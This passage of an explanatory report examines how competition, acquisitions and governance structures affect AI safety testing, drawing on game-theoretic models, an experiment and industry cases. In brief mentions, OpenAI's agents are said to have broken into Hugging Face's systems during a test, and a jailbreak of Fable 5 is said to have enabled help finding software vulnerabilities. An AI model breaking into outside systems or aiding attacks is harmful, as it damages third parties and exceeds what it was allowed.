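Developers often argue that releasing a model early to a limited group makes it safer, because they cannot anticipate in the lab everything that users will do. After Bing's chatbot misbehaved in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

He could be right. A laboratory test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of finding the fault that appears once in a million conversations, while a limited release with 10,000 conversations a day has a 63 percent chance of finding it within 100 days. A release to everyone would almost certainly reveal it on the first day, but would also produce about 100 dangerous answers before anyone could respond.

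The advantage of a limited release depends on how long it lasts. If the developer expanded the release after seven weeks, the typical time a model keeps the lead, it would have a 39 percent chance of finding the fault first, compared with 3 percent if it expanded after three days. Competition can shorten the limited release as well as the tests before it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations first, but planned to give the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days are enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. OpenAI was slower with Astra's most dangerous abilities. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and OpenAI planned to widen access to those abilities gradually through a separate programme. This gives more protection, because the general public does not get the riskiest abilities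 while the first group is still trying them. It is not publicly known whether Astra's first customers found any serious fault that the tests had missed.

A developer must also act on what its first users find. Microsoft went ahead with the Bing launch even though the forum complaint about its chatbot had come more than two months earlier. At least some of the rudeness that Scott thought impossible to discover in a laboratory had already appeared in a limited trial.

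The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Scott's point, because OpenAI learned something from it that its earlier tests had not shown. But the break-in harmed an outside company before any customer was involved, so limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the harm. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

### How long would testing last without rivals?

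Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o if Google had not been about to hold a conference. A company without competitors would still want revenue, and its investors might still press for a launch. It could also wait for years, or have less reason to test well if its customers had nowhere else to go.

Comparing GPT-4 with o3 does not establish whether competition shortened testing. OpenAI faced more competition by 2025, but it also had better automated tests and more experience, both of which could have shortened testing without making it worse. OpenAI has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, despite strong competition in 2026.

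Google's chatbot is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether competition speeds up releases. Google had the technology for more than a year and a half but chose not to offer it widely. It then announced Bard about two months after ChatGPT's success, while its own staff were still warning that the product was not ready. Google most likely acted then because it feared losing ground to OpenAI and Microsoft. But ChatGPT had also shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes, which made a launch more attractive even without the rivalry.

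Researchers can use formal models to compare results with and without rivals, but only by assuming how developers behave. Better evidence would require developers to record how long they planned to test each AI model and how long they tested it. If tests regularly ended ahead of schedule in the weeks around a competitor's launch, improved testing methods would be unlikely to be the reason.

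## The argument that rewarding speed lowers safety

Shorter testing does not always mean less safety. The argument that competition for speed does lower safety has four premises:

1. Arriving first with a new model pays much more than arriving second.
2. Safety work takes time or computing power that a company could use to arrive sooner.
3. Part of the harm from an accident falls on others.
4. Rivals cannot verify how much care each of them takes.

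On this argument, each company takes less care than it would if the companies decided together. A company that adds a month of tests pays for all of it, but shares the benefit with everyone an accident might have hurt. It may also lose the lead to a rival that skipped the tests. It might still add the month if its rivals promised to do the same and it could check that they did. The problem resembles the spending game between two cloud companies, except that outsiders can also get hurt.

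### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal version of this argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

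A team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies compete, and maximum capability and enmity are both 1. When choosing its safety level, neither company knows its own capability or its rival's.

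| Safety levels | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A chooses 0.9, B chooses 1 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Both choose 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A gains from a small cut in safety, which gives B a reason to cut too. They stop cutting when safety reaches 0.5. At that point, a further cut of 0.01 would raise A's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.005 because a win is now worth only 0.5. But the cut would also lower the value of a win by 0.01, and since A wins half the time, it would lose 0.005 on average. The companies end up with a 50 percent chance of disaster and half the payoff they would have had with full safety.

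In general, when no team knows any capabilities, each chooses

safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), but never more than 1.

With three companies, the safety level falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. With two companies and an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety. They also choose full safety if the maximum capability is 2, because capability then matters more than skimping on safety.

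Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for two companies with an enmity of 1.

| What the companies know | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A company takes risks to make up for its weakness when it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead when it is leading and knows a rival is close.

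In this example, the company that causes a disaster loses its entire prize, and the disaster leaves the company that lost the race no worse off. Both companies still take too little care, so the prize alone can cause the problem. Harm to the public would add to it.

The model fits the cloud companies poorly in one respect, because it has a single race with a single winner.

### A collective action problem

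In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield don't assume that the race ends. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and the pressure is the same as long as being ahead is worth something. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

In this argument, a company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A race raises the return on speed, so the company moves money away from safety. A rival that falls behind as a result then has a reason to do the same. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to do better by cutting back.

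Some collective action problems, such as price wars, benefit the public, but a race to cut safety hurts both the companies and the public. Askell and colleagues therefore don't object to competition as such, and companies that cooperated on safety could still compete in research.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability law and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, competition among AI companies is dangerous mainly where these pressures are weak.

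Cooperation is more likely, in their account, when:

- the companies trust each other
- all of them gain a lot if everyone takes care
- a company loses little if it takes care and the others don't
- a company gains little by being the only one to cut back
- all of them lose a lot if nobody takes care

In the two-company example, A gains less than 0.04 by cutting its safety to 0.9, but B loses almost 0.1. B may cut its own safety because it fears being the only careful company, even if it does not want to get ahead.

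Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They call this a worst case and don't find it plausible, because the people who run and staff companies also care about avoiding harm.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much each cause could contribute to the speed of an AI race. In the paper's hypothetical race, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent of computing power. Its results accumulate, so a slower developer has more safety research to draw on when it reaches each level of capability.

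At full speed, the developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A developer that takes one more month lowers the danger, but it gets its income later and may lose the prize. Gan calculates how much the danger must fall for a developer to accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the hazard is low and less close when it is high.

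| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Reduction in hazard needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| Later income is worth less | 0.25% |
| The developer ignores the other developers' losses | 0.50% |
| A rival may win the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | About 8.3% |

A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prospects of all three, but each developer counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Each therefore needs three times the reduction in risk, 0.75 percent instead of 0.25. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest of the increase, because a developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are evenly matched.

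Three developers bound by one rule would take another month if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, so they would accept a month that cut it by 3 percent. Developers acting separately would also accept that month if speed earned no prize, but with the prize they refuse it. At the racing speed, a developer accepts a delay only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent or less. The common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6 percent.

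One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it slowed to the pace set by the rule, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

The 7.5 percent figure is less informative than it looks. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. He attributed to the prize whatever impatience and the ignored losses could not explain.

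Removing one cause at a time is a better test, although the result depends on which cause is removed first. The table shows how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest.

| | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share if it is removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if it is removed second | 39% | 20% |
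| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. If a developer counts only a third of the damage, the danger must be three times as great to offset any private gain, including the prize.

The calculation fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the ignored losses are then enough to push developers past the speed Gan assumed, leaving no extra speed to attribute to the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that the risk during a very fast race should be higher than these general estimates. This is reasonable, but it means his main result depends on accepting a dangerous scenario.

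The model also leaves out what customers pay during the race. Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud companies earn billions from customers every month, so they have that income to consider as well as the prize at the end.

### More companies in the race

Each developer has more to gain from hurrying when it has more competitors. In Gan's calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. He assumes that each additional developer brings its own computing power and that, at the same research effort, the number of developers doesn't change how dangerous the industry is. If each additional developer instead adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

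In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a model in which companies must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves part of it from safety to speed, which raises the risk of disaster once one of the companies develops artificial general intelligence.

They also find that in markets above a critical size, companies race even though they expect a net loss from winning. For example, suppose the technology has an 80 percent chance of working and earning the winner $20 billion. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs every company $100 billion. The winner then loses $4 billion on average. But if a rival wins, a company loses $20 billion on average, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. It therefore races, although it would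 prefer that nobody did.

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. How many companies there should be is therefore a separate question from whether a given merger would help.

### When rivals hold back

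Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two companies interested only in profit may slow down without any agreement. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace in the background. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both companies' profits.

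The companies' choices depend on how dangerous racing is, how fast safety research advances, and how profits respond to capability. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

| Danger of racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The companies race |
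| Between the two limits | They may race or hold back |
| Above (1 − g)α | They hold back if they start close enough to the level that safety research can handle |

If α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 when safety research moves at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at 90 percent of full speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because a company gives up less growth by waiting for it.

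Between the limits, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races too. If it holds back until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396, or 1.5 percent less, so it keeps racing. But if two level companies both held back, each would get 0.40. They can sustain this if each holds back as long as the other does and races permanently once either one has raced.

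Companies are thus more careful when they are in danger themselves. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about losses to society. The argument that rewarding speed lowers safety is therefore strongest for accidents that would badly hurt outsiders but leave the company in business.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Between the two limits, restraint lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant danger, the delay can be about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

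### An experiment with pairs of people

Formal models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

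Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

The round also paid a small sum, shown here in points for the first player.

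| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

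The rules made a narrow lead very valuable. The next table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice could nearly double a player's earnings, even at the highest risk. If both players always chose Unsafe, they lost heavily in the 60 and 90 percent risk groups but gained slightly in the 10 percent group. Players in the low-risk group therefore faced little conflict between their individual and shared interests.

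After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more Safe choices at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict their behaviour, but it did not.

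They added the 10 percent group later. It differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, depending on the analysis. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65 to 70 percent of the time. But in the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could explain the result. Some pairs may have contained two people who both liked to choose Unsafe.

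The evidence that falling behind causes risk-taking is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was instead estimated to raise the odds of another Unsafe choice.

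The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone for the same rewards. Setbacks hurt only the player who caused them, so the game did not test how people treat risks to others. Unlike the participants, a company deciding on a release has lawyers and safety staff, and it has far more than £2 at stake.

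The possible tendency to take risks when a rival does carries over best from the experiment. Participants could see exactly how careful their rivals were but still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Seeing a rival's choices is evidently not enough to ensure safety if the only response is to copy them.

Fernández Domingos and Han also cite a 2026 Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds, as a work that describes AI development as a race. In the study, 272 experts from around the world prioritized AI risks. Such a survey can show how seriously experts take a danger, but not how companies respond to it.

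### If the second company catches up within weeks

Being first is worth little if the lead soon disappears, and recent leads lasted a median of about seven weeks by Epoch AI's count. A company that comes second can also learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and may know better what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues accept that these advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first, and say that a race to the bottom is less likely when they do.

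A short lead can still be valuable if the prize is large enough. Suppose a seven-week lead changed the odds at the same rate as in Gan's calculation. It would raise one developer's chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 36 percent. If the prize were $1 trillion, that increase would be worth about $27 billion, far more than most safety tests cost.

Short leads weaken the argument that rewarding speed lowers safety, because they reduce the reward for releasing first. But each week of testing also uses up a larger share of a short lead, so the pressure to release quickly remains. The objection is strongest where customers stay with their supplier and weakest where developers believe that one breakthrough will decide the market.

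### If safety work improves the product

Companies racing to release AI models still have good commercial reasons to do some safety work. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful, and a test that finds a fault before release can save the company an expensive repair.

But the argument concerns only the safety work that a company would drop to go faster. Suppose a developer could usefully run $10 million of tests, and the first $6 million pays for itself through better products. Under competition, the developer would still run those tests but might cut the remaining $4 million. Askell and colleagues therefore assume only that safety work adds less to speed than other spending does, so it may still add some.

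Better safety research may also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's calculation, developers spend more on capability when safety research becomes more productive. This cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk, so risk still falls overall.

### If customers, insurers and courts punish failures

A company that expects to pay for its failures has good reason to prevent them. Customers may leave or demand lower prices, insurers may charge more, and courts may award damages. In theory, if everyone knew exactly how dangerous a product was and the harm fell only on its buyers, the market would produce the right amount of safety.

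AI meets neither condition. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model, and that even its developer may not understand it well enough to predict its failures. If buyers waited to see what goes wrong, they would learn too late to prevent a catastrophe.

A court also cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a $1 billion test would halve that chance. The test would prevent $2.5 billion in damage on average, so a company that could pay for all the damage would run it. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion would save only $250 million on average, so it would skip the test. Amazon therefore has more reason than a startup to worry about such a judgment, provided that a court would hold it responsible. Insurance would not solve the problem if the damage were too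 large for an insurer to cover.

Customers are most willing to pay for safety that benefits them. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data or invent figures, and it can test for these faults before signing a contract. The bank gains much less from the model refusing to help a stranger attack a power grid, and it may object if the model also refuses harmless requests.

Microsoft's experience with facial recognition is an example of this limit. The company warned in 2018 that customers could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation. Safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they earn if neither courts nor regulators require them, as Askell and colleagues explain. Regulation would make the company's competitors pay for the same safeguards.

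### If outsiders can check

Outside evaluators could show each company that its rivals are taking care. OpenAI's agreements with such firms suggest that at least one developer can be checked this way. Turning the results into a comparison that rivals trust is harder. Askell and colleagues note that even technical experts find it hard to measure how safe a model is, and two evaluators may use different tests.

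What the evaluators reveal also matters. Learning how capable their rivals are leads companies to take more risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but helps them hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's newer one. This is because companies in the first model choose their safety level once, while those in the second can respond whenever a rival speeds up. The second model fits cloud companies and AI developers better because they compete repeatedly, but it still requires them to discover a breach soon enough to respond.

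Checking safety work does not by itself remove the reward for speed. The White House accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, provides for outside audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan calculates that if every developer used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because developers would also spend more on capability. By the same calculation, adding a common limit on capability research would lower the risk to 4 percent.

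Audits are therefore a partial answer even if they work well, because companies must promise to take care before audits can make that promise believable.

### Cloud companies with business customers

A cloud company gains less from being first than the developer of a model does. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell several developers' models, they can keep a customer who prefers another developer's new release. They therefore lose less from a delay to one model than a developer with nothing else to sell does, although Google still wants Gemini to outcompete other models.

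Business customers also give cloud companies a reason to invest in some kinds of safety. A large customer can test a model on its own work, negotiate who pays for certain failures, and move its other cloud business to a competitor if something goes wrong. These pressures do most to improve reliability, privacy and the security of the customer's own data.

The argument's best-supported premises are that safety work takes time or computing power and that accidents can hurt outsiders. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses computing power that the company could otherwise use to train or sell models. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that was not part of the test. A cloud customer would have little reason to pay more to prevent such an attack unless it thought it might be the next victim.

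Business customers can only partly verify a model's quality and safety. A bank can check whether a model answers its questions correctly, but it can't see how thoroughly the developer looked for dangerous abilities, or which tests rival developers skipped. Competition for business customers is therefore most likely to weaken the tests that protect people other than the developer and its customers.

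## What acquisitions and investments do to safety

When a larger company buys or funds an AI developer, the developer's safety commitments may survive or weaken, but that alone does not determine whether the industry as a whole becomes safer. A purchase could weaken those commitments and still slow the race among developers by removing a competitor. It could also put too much power in one company's hands, even if the commitments remain intact.

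### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI technology, according to the Guardian's 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Facebook had apparently wanted DeepMind too, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. That interest put the founders in a good position to set conditions.

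The Verge wrote that the board's scope and membership had always been unclear, and reports conflict on who controlled it. Futurism, relaying an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, described an ethics board controlled by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team. But *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. These may have been two different boards, or the founders may have lost control of a single board.

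According to the same report, DeepMind's managers sought more independence by proposing a partial spinout or a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, but Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and in The Verge's view, Google could hardly give it anything like nonprofit status if it wanted a return on its money.

The founders had less bargaining power after the sale. In 2014 they could have turned Google down and talked to Facebook, but by 2021 Google owned the company and covered its losses, so they could only ask. A founder who wants safety conditions therefore has the best chance of getting them before signing, and needs to specify in the contract who can enforce them later.

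A more recent dispute shows why the exact terms matter. Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The post argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Without the text of the sale agreement, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a promise or the promise was narrower than people remember.

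Hassabis kept some influence after the sale. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI laboratory, and he now runs the combined unit. He has also called for a US standards body to oversee companies that build the most advanced models. He may have more say over AI safety now than he would have had running a small independent laboratory, but Google can take that away by replacing him.

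### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's license allowed it to put OpenAI's models into its own products without buying the company. The two companies therefore set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies agreed on capability levels at which the board had to review a model before its first release or its use in another product. They established the process in 2021 and later applied it to several models, including GPT-4.

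The New Yorker has since reported that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine in 2022 without the board's clearance. Its reporters drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* called the test a possible factor in the board's decision to remove Altman in 2023, and reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

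Some of this account has independent support. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before its launch, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public testing to November 2022. Microsoft (2023) confirmed in a guide to the new Bing that the version it launched in February 2023 ran partly on GPT-4. This evidence does not establish that the Indian test used GPT-4 or that the board had not approved the test, and those claims rest on The New Yorker's sources.

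Microsoft's description of the board and The New Yorker's account could both be accurate, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 before the full launch but not before the trial. A company in a hurry could argue that a trial in one country doesn't count as a release, so a review rule needs to set a limit on how many outside users a test can have before review is required.

OpenAI was in a weak position because Microsoft could run the model itself. A developer that keeps the only copy of a model can refuse to run it. Once an investor has its own copy, the developer can only object, and then sue or end the partnership if the investor goes ahead. Microsoft's full launch of the new Bing fits this pattern, since it also went ahead despite a reported warning from OpenAI.

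By these accounts, the developer was the more cautious partner in this case. OpenAI was under no less pressure to release its own products, as its later hurry with GPT-4o shows. One possible explanation is that a company sees the risks of a partner's launch more clearly than those of its own.

### Anthropic's investors after the listing

Anthropic has tried to keep its largest investors out of its decisions by separating ownership from votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

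| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

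Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't vote those shares. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the other 50.1 percent, so four of them can direct it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

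The trust has a different kind of power. Its trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but they choose most of the directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which wants them to have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Their power to choose most of the board is fairly recent. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that the trust elected only one of five directors in December 2023, according to an Anthropic spokesperson.

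Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh the company's public mission and the people it affects against the interests of shareholders. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason. The law therefore lets directors choose safety over profit, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

None of these arrangements removes the influence that Amazon and Google have as suppliers and lenders. Anthropic must pay for computing whether or not it has a new model to sell, and some of Google's promised investment depends on Anthropic's revenue. A delay that cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales could also hold up billions in new investment if the company missed a target as a result. Directors appointed by the trust would face that cost too.

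The arrangement therefore protects much better against an investor's orders than against commercial pressure. It also relies on the trustees noticing when the founders themselves are rushing. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. There is no public case yet of the trust overruling the founders on a release.

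### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

An investor may also want a developer to be more careful. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make the model help find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

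Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to a person quoted in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. According to GeekWire, Axios reported that at least five companies did so on the Thursday night and Friday before the order. Amazon told reporters only that governments often ask large cloud companies about security and that it does not share the details.

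*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions concern about unauthorized access from China as another reason for the order, besides the warning. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, said the government acted only after concluding that Anthropic had not done enough to fix the problem.

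Amazon had a lot to lose from the order. A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.9 billion on its holding, and AWS also earned fees and rent from Claude. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have spoken up mainly to help its own Nova models, which would have needed an implausible amount of new business to offset such a loss.

Amazon may have been protecting its cloud customers, who would suffer if attackers used Fable 5 to find weaknesses in their software. If so, it acted as a check because it had other business at risk, and its stake in Anthropic mattered little. The other companies' motives are harder to judge, because a direct competitor with no stake in Anthropic could gain from the removal of Anthropic's best model even if the danger was real.

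Whether the order made anyone safer is also disputed. Anthropic acknowledged the jailbreak but said it revealed only limited vulnerabilities and that other public models could do similar things, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from their research. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

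If the reports are right, Amazon could not stop the release through its shares, so it went to the government. It could have stopped selling the model on AWS, but customers could still have bought it directly from Anthropic. A cloud company can thus usefully warn others about a developer it hosts and funds, but the warning does little unless someone with authority over the developer acts on it.

### Which protections last

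A contract protects safety only if someone can enforce it. DeepMind's founders became employees of the company that had made them the promise, so they could hardly sue it without risking their jobs. OpenAI remained a separate company and could have sued Microsoft over the test in India, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing. A safety clause would be stronger if an independent party could enforce it and both sides had to publish its terms.

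Voting rights are harder to ignore than a promise, but they can also fail if the people who use them need others to cooperate. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and in November 2023 they used their power to dismiss Sam Altman. After pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, he returned within five days and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients that the same could not happen there.

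Anthropic's voting structure would withstand such a campaign better, because investors with no votes can't replace the trust's directors. But the staff could still threaten to leave, and the cloud companies could still offer them jobs. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible there. It's also unclear whether investors overruled a safety decision at OpenAI. The directors said they had lost confidence in Altman, and people still disagree about how much safety had to do with it.

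Founders who run a company can influence it without a clause or vote, but their influence ends when they leave or change their minds. KSL reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. An outsider with a majority of the votes would then need more than one election to replace most of the directors. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

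These plans make a hostile takeover less likely, but they also make it harder for shareholders to remove directors who are careless about safety. Voting rights that prevent investors from taking control protect safety only as long as the people who have it are more careful than the investors would be.

### The case for fewer developers

Even if a purchase weakens one developer's safety commitments, it might make the industry safer by leaving fewer companies in the race. Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave an early account of both sides in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. Training one is expensive, but serving another customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. If training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year, the first-year cost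 per customer is $110 with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

A company with fewer rivals can test for longer because it is less likely to lose customers during a delay. It also bears more of the losses from its own accidents. Each of the three developers in Gan's calculation counted only a third of the industry's losses, whereas a sole developer would count them all. Even a sole developer would ignore harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

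Fewer developers are also easier to supervise. A regulator with fifty inspectors can assign ten to each of five companies or twenty-five to each of two. Fewer companies also need fewer agreements among themselves. Later formal work supports the basic argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for example, find that spreading the same resources over more companies raises the risk of disaster. But such models mostly cover accidents during a race, and they leave out what a company might do with its power after winning.

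### The case against

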